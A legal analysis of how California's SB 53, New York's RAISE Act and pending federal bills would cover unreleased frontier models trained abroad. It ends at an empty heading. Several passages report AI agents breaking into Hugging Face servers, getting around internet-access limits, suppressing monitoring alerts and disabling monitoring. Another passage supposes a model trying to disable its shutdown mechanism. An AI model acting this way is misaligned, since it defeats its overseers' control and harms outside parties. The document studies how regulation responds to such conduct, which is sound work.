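California's SB 53 probably covers an unreleased model trained in Saudi Arabia if a large company based in California trained it. New York's RAISE Act covers the same model only if some of its development or operation takes place in New York. Both laws regulate companies based on training compute, so a developer can have duties even if it has no customers. But the duties are mostly to write safety plans and report on them. Neither law requires a company to get state approval before training or using a model.

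### Training makes a company a frontier developer

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model built only to predict the shapes of proteins would not count as a foundation model, however much computation its training used.

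The definition of a frontier developer does not mention sales, users or the location of the chips. The California company in Cases A, B and D met the definition on the first day of its training run, because planned computation counts. It is still a frontier developer in Case D, where the weights are in storage, because it "has trained" the model.

Most of the duties that cover internal use apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose corporate group passes the $500 million revenue test. The revenue can come from any business in any country, so an investment bank that trained its own frontier model would count as a large frontier developer if it passed the revenue test.

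Because of the revenue test, how the law applies to a developer depends partly on its sales. A start-up that raised several billion dollars from investors, spent it on a model for internal use and sold nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because investors' money is not revenue.

### Duties that begin before release

The main SB 53 duty triggered by deployment is publishing a transparency report, which must include summaries of risk assessments if the developer is large. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could send an unreleased model to a testing firm without publishing a report on it.

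A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

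The framework must cover several topics that concern unreleased models. The company must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

The statute leaves most of the framework's content to the company, which decides what level of hacking ability is dangerous and what to do about it. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the statute, so a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little.

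A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that late amendments removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

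Only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty, and only from a large developer. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3 percent of turnover. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to.

California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the newer law dropped these requirements and focuses on deployment. That is a fair description of what the Legislature removed, but it understates the law's duties for internal use.

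### When does internal use become extensive?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity and ask whether the word refers to how long or how much a company uses the model, how far it integrates the model into its work, or how heavily it relies on the output. The word appears in only one of the framework's topics, the review of safeguards. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries do not depend on extensive use, although Kwon and Casper describe it as the threshold that triggers obligations.

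Suppose the company in Case A finishes training and its staff gradually start using the model.

| Time after training | What happens | Is the use extensive? |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Six researchers test the model in an isolated environment | Almost certainly not |
| Week 3 | Forty engineers try it on real code and check every change | Probably not |
| Week 6 | Two researchers use it to run 5,000 agents on experiments for the next model | Yes by volume, no by number of staff |
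| Week 12 | Two thousand engineers use it every day | Yes on almost any measure |

Week 6 is the difficult case because only two people are using the model, but it is doing more work than ever, with less supervision. SB 53 addresses models that evade control or carry out cyberattacks without human oversight, so the volume of work and the model's permissions seem better tests than the number of employees using it. But a company could reasonably prefer to count employees, because that is easy and the statute doesn't rule it out.

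The company might also argue that it never decided to use the model extensively, because teams started using it one after another. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the law as requiring the company to explain in its framework, before extensive use, what safeguards it has and why it considers them adequate. On this reading, a company that reached week 12 without a review would have a problem, even if nobody had formally approved the wider use.

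A company could avoid the dispute by putting a number in its framework. It might promise a review before letting more than 100 employees use a model or running more than 1,000 agents at once. The attorney general could then enforce that promise without proving what "extensively" means.

New York can also settle the question by regulation, because its law gives a new state office general power to write rules. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services the much narrower power to decide which federal standards can replace the state's incident reporting. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year from 2027, but it does not have to review the term "extensively".

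In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A governor's order cannot amend SB 53, so any binding definition would still need a basis in statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

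### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, even if the incident comes from internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But California concluded that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

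This conclusion is understandable because, under the definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nothing at Hugging Face came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a material increase in catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access, but they may not have deceived anyone to do it. A later disclosure fits this category better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

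California is also using older laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its practices were a public nuisance and its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

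*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that the public should not have to pay for protection from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Public nuisance law has no compute threshold and does not require a product to be on sale, so a win for the state could do more about unreleased models than SB 53 has so far. However, the state would normally have to wait for harm or a visible danger before suing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

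### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text on March 27, 2026. She had objected that the original bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

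Many summaries describe the earlier version of New York's law. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute and banned them from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement drops the ban, which would have done little about unreleased models because it covered only deployment.

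The final text of New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of frontier models, frontier developers and large frontier developers almost word for word. It also imposes similar duties, with some differences in timing and enforcement.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers, with a yearly review | The same, but described "in detail" |
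| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the state office accepts |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
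| Transparency report | On deployment | On deployment |
| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's deadline for reporting an incident starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, even if it has not reached a final finding. This could matter when different teams in a company each know part of what happened. But New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in might still not be reportable.

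New York's registration duty has no equivalent in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the program's costs. The statement gives the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but need not list its models. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to the costs it owes. That adds up to $365,000 a year, a very small sum for a large AI company.

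New York's law covers only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates in the state, "in whole or in part". It therefore depends on the model's connection to New York, whereas California's law starts from the developer. Under New York's law, a company with a large office in Manhattan could have duties for the chatbot it sells in the state but none for a stronger model that it builds and uses elsewhere.

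The word "part" loosens this limit, because a model is partly developed in New York if a Manhattan team does some of the post-training, even if the main run takes place in Riyadh. A large Wall Street firm that writes training code in New York and rents Saudi chips would have duties for its model even if it never plans to release the model.

"Operating" is harder to interpret. If an engineer in Manhattan sends requests to a model running on servers in Riyadh, the model arguably operates in Riyadh, but someone in New York is using it. The users' location seems the better test, as it does under the EU AI Act. The list does not include storage, so keeping a copy of the weights in a New York data centre would probably not bring the model under New York's law.

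### Can California regulate a run in Riyadh?

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's SB 53 does not expressly restrict its scope to developers based in the state and may therefore apply to developers elsewhere. A court would have to decide what link to California is enough for the law to apply.

California courts presume that a state statute does not govern events outside the state unless the Legislature showed that it should. A head office in California does not automatically overcome this presumption. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), employees of Oracle, which was then based in California, used the state's unfair competition law to claim unpaid overtime for work in other states. Oracle had decided in California which employees were exempt from overtime, but the California Supreme Court still rejected this claim, partly because making that decision was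 not itself unlawful.

This reasoning helps the case for applying SB 53. A company violates the law by failing to publish a framework, send a summary or report an incident, and if the company is run from San Francisco, those failures would normally happen there. The training run in Riyadh only determines whether the company is one of the developers the law regulates.

The duty to follow the framework is harder to apply abroad. If the alleged violation was poor security at a Saudi data centre, much of the relevant conduct took place there. The state could argue that the definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use without limiting where they occur, and that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally.

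The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution sets further limits. A state needs a significant connection to a company and a dispute before it can apply its own law, and its courts need jurisdiction over the company. A headquarters in San Francisco meets both requirements for the California company, but the developer in Case C has no comparable connection. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the German carmaker could not be sued in California over events in Argentina, even though a subsidiary sold many of its cars in the state. The developer in Case C has a weaker connection to California than Daimler did, because it has no customers there.

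A Texas company that sells a chatbot in California and keeps a stronger model for its own staff falls between these two cases. California can regulate the chatbot, but the sales have little to do with a model that was trained in Riyadh and used in Austin. Even though the company fits SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, it would have a good argument that the statute's duties for the internal model do not apply to it.

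The Constitution also gives Congress power over commerce between states and with foreign countries, and courts infer from this that states may not burden such commerce too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms were in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere.

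The pork decision gives SB 53 only limited support, because it concerned meat sold in California, and an unreleased model is not sold there. *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) is a closer comparison. It concerned a California law that gave artists a share of the price when a Californian resold their work. A federal appeals court held that California could not apply the law to sales in other states merely because the seller lived in California.

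A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly regulates a foreign training run because the company is Californian, but California probably has the better argument, particularly because reporting on a run costs very little compared with the run itself. The art law set a term of a sale in another state, whereas SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish and report information from its own offices. The pork decision also weakened the reasoning behind the art case.

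The state laws could face more legal trouble if they conflict with US foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that, like these, required companies to disclose information about events abroad. Insurers had to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The state wanted to help Holocaust survivors collect on those policies, but the law interfered with agreements the President had made with European governments.

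Training a model in Saudi Arabia does not obviously bring SB 53 into conflict with US policy towards that country. But if the US government agreed to create an extended hub there and promised that only federal law would govern it, the developer could argue that California was interfering with the agreement. This argument would be separate from any attempt by Congress to override state AI laws. Without such a promise, the hub's rules would not release a company in San Francisco from its duties to California, because Saudi Arabia can set aside only its own law.

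### Applying the state laws to Cases A to D

The table assumes that each developer had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that New York's law has taken effect.

| Case | Does SB 53 apply? | Does the RAISE Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A: staff in San Francisco use the model | Yes, including the duties for internal use | Only if some development or operation takes place in New York |
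| B: the model runs in the zone and results go to the EU | Probably, with the same duties | Only with the same link to New York |
| C: internal use by a developer with no EU or US links | Not in practice | No |
| D: the California company stores the model | Yes, mainly the framework and its security rules | Only if some development took place in New York |

California's law applies most easily in Case A, because both the company's management and the model's users are in the state. The company must follow its framework for the model and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use risk assessments. It does not have to publish a transparency report, so the public might never learn that the model exists.

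In Case B the company has moved all use of the model abroad. This could help it stay outside the EU AI Act if it also blocked access from Europe, but SB 53's rules on internal use are not limited to use in California. The company would still have to include the model in its framework and report on the risks of using it in Riyadh.

The text of SB 53 covers Case C, since the developer is "a person who has trained" a frontier model, but California has no constitutional basis for applying it. If the model broke into a server in San Francisco, the harm would give California an interest in the case. But California courts would also ask whether the developer had deliberately directed its conduct at the state, which would be hard to show for a break-in that nobody ordered.

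In Case D, the company must still explain in its framework how it secures the weights, but it has no internal use to assess while the model stays in storage. If someone stole the weights, SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or some other listed harm. New York's law has the same gap, so a company might not have to tell either state that its most capable model had been stolen.

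Company structure can also change the results for Cases A, B and D. Suppose the California company sets up a Saudi subsidiary that trains the model. SB 53 adds the parent's revenue to the subsidiary's when deciding whether the subsidiary is a large frontier developer, but it does not expressly give the parent the subsidiary's duties. The parent could argue that it had not trained the model and that California has no jurisdiction over a company in Riyadh. This argument would be weak if engineers in San Francisco planned and directed the run, because the parent would then have helped train the model. It would be much stronger if the subsidiary had its own engineers and made its own decisions.

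## Would the bills before the US Congress cover them?

Several bills before Congress would cover some unreleased models, including ones trained abroad, but none had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, because it would let the government stop a company from using its own model. It would also override parts of state laws such as California's SB 53, so developers of some models that California covers now would have almost no duties for those models under either law.

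Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which covers topics ranging from frontier models to job training. In July they introduced its core as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). Each pair of sponsors includes a Republican and a Democrat.

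S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. As far as public reports show, neither chamber had passed either bill by early December. Both lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

| | S. 2938 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
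| Which developers does it cover? | Anyone who makes or owns a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in US interstate or foreign commerce | Those that train a model above 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year | Those operating in US interstate or foreign commerce that train a model above 10^26 operations |
| Does internal use carry duties? | Yes, government testing | Yes, mainly for large developers | Yes, mainly for large developers |
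| Does training abroad count? | The text sets no limit on location | The text sets no limit on location | The text sets no limit on location |
| What is the penalty without a release? | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, or up to $10 million for violating an emergency order |

### Compulsory testing under S. 2938

S. 2938 would create a program in the Department of Energy to test AI models for signs that they might escape control, deceive their operators or threaten critical infrastructure, among other dangers. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. The bill would cover a company from the time it takes steps to start a training run. It has no revenue test, so a start-up without customers would have the same duties as Google.

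The bill also bans developers from deploying a system unless they take part in the program. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the system "outside the custody of the developer". In Case A, the California company could therefore let every employee in San Francisco use its Saudi-trained model without violating the ban.

The company would still face a fine under S. 2938, which imposes at least $1 million a day on anyone who violates either the ban or the duty to take part. If the company refused for ten weeks to let the Energy Department test its internal model, it would owe at least $70 million. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

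S. 2938 is much weaker on what happens after the tests, because the company would have to take part but wouldn't have to pass. It would receive a report on the risks and recommendations for containing them, but it could ignore the advice. The company could keep using the model, and even sell it, even if the model had tried to disable its own shutdown mechanism during testing. The bill also sets no deadline for testing a new model, so staff might use one for months first. These gaps exist partly because the program is meant to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend permanent rules, including any licensing requirements.

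The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers unreleased models. It covers systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the Supreme Court has read "in commerce" narrowly in some older laws. In *Gulf Oil v. Copp Paving* (1974), it held that local sales of asphalt concrete were not sales in commerce merely because the asphalt was used in interstate highways. A company could similarly argue that a model it uses only for research is not in commerce, even if the research leads to products that are. This argument is weak in Case A, where engineers in California exchange work with a model in Riyadh all day. It is stronger in Case D, particularly if the company never meant to use the model commercially.

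In a data zone set up as a virtual hub, the weights would be stored on a Saudi provider's machines. This probably wouldn't count as deployment, because the provider would have no right to use the model. Giving the model to a separately incorporated Saudi subsidiary looks more like providing access outside the developer's custody, in which case the ban would apply.

A much larger draft from Sen. Blackburn's office also includes compulsory testing. One part of it has the same headings as S. 2938, including an obligation to participate and an evaluation program.

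### Internal use in the Obernolte and Trahan bills

The June draft follows the state laws closely, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework covering how it decides whether to use a model internally and how it manages the risks. The draft omits California's word "extensively", so it wouldn't matter whether two researchers running 5,000 agents counts as extensive use. Licensed outside organisations would check the company's compliance every six months.

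The June draft would require the government to set up a confidential channel for reports on internal-use risks, but would not require companies to send any. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report, with a summary due every three months or on another schedule the government accepts. It drops the June draft's requirement that the framework explain how the company manages internal-use risks, but the framework would still have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally.

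The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers, up from two in the June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Group's finances over the past 36 months | Main duties that cover internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration and summaries of internal-use risks |
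| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with reports at least every six months |

A start-up with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent on an internal model, because spending alone does not move a company up a tier.

Both bills would require companies to report more incidents than California does, because they would count loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, as in the Hugging Face incident. The June draft also counts any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, and agents getting around OpenAI's limits on internet access fit that description well. The FRONTIER Act drops that category and does not define loss of control. If the model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because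 it was able to stop the agents, but that would be hard to argue about agents that had already taken over another company's server.

### Ordering a company to stop using its own model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

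An order would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. For example, if the Secretary restricted the model in Case A, the California company could not avoid the order by training a smaller model for its staff on the restricted model's answers.

But the standard for issuing an order is high. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the risk must also be present or impending. The 2026 break-ins did far less harm, but the test concerns what a model might do. The Secretary could have argued that a model that had twice got around its restrictions might do much worse next time. OpenAI would have called that speculation, and a court might have agreed.

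This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Another bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). This ability would be as useful for an internal model as for a public one.

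### Training abroad and storage

Federal courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough. The FRONTIER Act relies on such a reference. It covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and only models "made available or used" in that commerce.

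The presumption would not help the California company much in Case A, because managers in San Francisco would have to publish, report and arrange audits, and staff there would use the model. In Case B, the company could argue that a model running only in Saudi Arabia and sending results only to Europe is not used in US commerce. The government would probably answer that an American company was paying for the model and directing it from California. The June draft's definition of a model does not mention commerce, so it would cover Case B more easily. Neither bill would realistically cover Case C, where the developer has no connection to the United States.

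Models that are only stored are a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act. If nobody has made a model available or used it in commerce, it arguably isn't a frontier model under the bill, however much computation its training took. The company in Case D might then have no duty to report the theft of its model's weights. This seems to be an oversight, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from storing a model.

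The definition of an affiliate also needs revision. It covers companies connected by control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it would exclude a Saudi subsidiary that the California company owned directly but include that subsidiary's own subsidiary. The definition affects which companies' money counts toward the tiers and which companies an emergency order binds.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

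Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. They had published no text by mid-September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

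Blocking releases would not affect a model that the company never planned to release. The duty of care might cover such a model, because design begins long before release, but a company could deny that an internal research model is a product. Klobuchar also wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. Whether this would affect unreleased models depends on whether the tests would have to take place before internal use or only before release.

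In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and the company would have to go to court afterwards. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

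### Which state duties would disappear?

The June draft would preempt, or override, some state laws. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect frontier AI laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act most.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" means later than the federal law, SB 53 would survive, because it is already in force. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which shows that the sponsors intend otherwise.

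The FRONTIER Act could leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now. Suppose a San Francisco investment bank with $5 billion in yearly revenue spends $600 million over three years to train a frontier model for its own traders. Under California's SB 53, it is a large frontier developer, so it must follow a safety framework and regularly submit summaries of internal-use risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be in the lowest tier because it spent less than $1 billion. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not need a framework or summaries, and California could probably no longer require them.

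The bank loses its state duties because the preemption clause is broader than the federal duties. The clause protects any company that trains or owns an AI model "for internal use or for use by a third party", whatever its size. In Case D, California could lose its power to require a report on stolen weights, even if the stored model fell outside the federal reporting duty.

The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks, but its preemption clause has no such delay. For up to a year, a company might have no duty under state or federal law to maintain a framework. In the June draft, the transparency duties would expire three years after enactment, so its framework requirement could be in force for as little as two years.

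Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the June draft gave uniformity as a main reason for it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US government's aim as replacing a patchwork of state laws and reducing the burden on companies. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). State laws on internal models still differ little, because New York copied most of its duties from California. The argument for uniformity is more persuasive when applied to laws that other states might pass.

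A federal law would also reach companies that state laws struggle to cover. California would have difficulty regulating a model that a Texas company trained in Riyadh and used only in Austin, but Congress would not. The FRONTIER Act could be a clear improvement over state law for such a model.

Critics think the states would give up too much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but considers it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause addresses part of this objection, but not the problem of the investment bank. A safety group also complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate has opposed preemption before, voting 99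 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would let states keep their general laws, so California's public nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state might also be able to require developers to isolate their models during hacking tests, since such a rule is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Congress could prevent most of the losses by overriding a state duty only where a similar federal duty is already in force for the same company and model.

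## Would duties triggered by training compute close the gap?

A duty triggered by training compute would cover many of the unreleased models that market-entry rules miss. It can begin before a model exists, and it doesn't depend on what the developer does with the model afterwards. But the law has to place the duty on someone within its jurisdiction, and the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

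### Estimating a run before it starts

A developer can estimate a run's computation from two numbers it chooses in advance: how many parameters (weights) the model will have, and how many tokens it will train on. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The usual formula is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. The software then performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 5 × 10^11 (500 billion) parameters that trains on 4 × 10^13 (40 trillion) tokens therefore takes:

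6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is the run in Cases A to D. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 and finish the run in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. Half as many chips would take about 70 days. The assumed rate is well below each chip's theoretical maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

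The formula is only approximate. Many recent models use just some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Reinforcement learning adds computation that the formula leaves out, because the model must generate many trial answers. This matters little for a run far above a threshold, but a developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly be unsure whether it will exceed 10^26.

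A developer can calculate training compute whether or not it has customers. It needs the figure early to reserve enough chips, so a law can require notice, a security plan or a risk assessment before training starts. SB 53 uses such early figures by counting planned computation, whereas the EU's early notice applies only to providers. Under a compute trigger, a company that trains a model for sale and then decides to keep it in-house has the same duties throughout.

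### The 2023 executive order

The US government briefly had a reporting duty triggered by training compute. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to explain how they protected their training runs and weights, and share the results of their safety tests. They had to report even if they didn't plan to release the model, but they didn't have to run any particular test or wait for permission.

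The order also covered anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000 chips in the example would have about that capacity if they sustained 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed them in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

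### Developer, operator or host state?

Whether US law can apply to a training run in Riyadh depends on who owes the duty, because the run's size alone does not link it to the United States.

If the developer owes the duty, the link is normally where the company is headquartered or incorporated. A US law could therefore apply to the California company even when it trains in Saudi Arabia, which would cover Cases A, B and D. This would be particularly useful in Case D, because training the model creates the duty even if the company only stores the weights afterwards. In Case C the developer has no US link, so only its own country could impose the duty on this basis.

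The law could instead place the duty on the data centre's operator. If the run took place in Amazon's planned Saudi region, Congress could require Amazon, as a US company, to report any customer planning a run above the threshold, whatever the customer's nationality. This could cover all four cases, and it is probably the most realistic way for US law to cover Case C before the model does any harm.

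An operator knows roughly how much computation it supplies because it bills for it. In the example, 100,000 chips running for 35 days come to about 83 million chip-hours. Amazon could use that figure to work out the largest model the customer might have trained, but it might not know whether the customer was training one large model or many small ones, or running a finished one. The law would probably have to make operators ask, much as banks have to ask where money comes from. Operators also can't easily judge whether a model is dangerous, so they are better suited to giving notice or refusing service than to testing models.

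Some runs would have no outside operator, so a company that owns its chips or operates its own extended hub would be reporting on itself. If a Saudi company owned the data centre, the US would need another way to impose the duty, such as conditions on chip export licences. Virtual hubs raise a further problem because the draft Saudi law requires their providers to be incorporated in Saudi Arabia, so Amazon would need a local subsidiary to provide one. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rules addressed a similar problem by making US cloud companies responsible for identity checks by their foreign resellers.

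As the host state, Saudi Arabia could cover all four cases if it kept the power to apply a compute trigger inside its hubs. No other country's legislature can require Saudi Arabia to apply such a trigger, but Saudi Arabia could commit to it in an agreement. A guest country negotiating an extended hub could ask for notice of every large training run there, and a treaty could extend the arrangement to other host states.

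Environmental law has precedents for this. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires countries to notify their neighbours about planned projects, such as nuclear power stations, that are likely to cause significant harm across a border. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that a country must assess a planned industrial activity that may cause such harm, particularly to a shared resource. The comparison is imperfect because a pulp mill's pollution is much easier to predict than an unfinished model's behaviour. Saudi Arabia could also reasonably object that most large training runs harm nobody.

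| Who owes the duty? | Nexus for a run abroad | Cases covered | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Headquarters or incorporation in the legislating state | A, B and D | Training through an independent foreign subsidiary |
| Data-centre operator | The operator's own nationality | All four, if the operator is from the legislating state | Owning the chips or renting from a foreign operator |
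| Host state | Its own territory | All four | Moving the run to another country |

Although the host state has the strongest legal position, it may have the least motive to impose a duty. Saudi Arabia is trying to attract AI companies, and a developer that disliked its rules could move the training run to a country without any. A duty on the developer is the hardest of the three to escape by moving, because changing a company's nationality is slower and more expensive than renting different chips.

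### Capable models below 10^26

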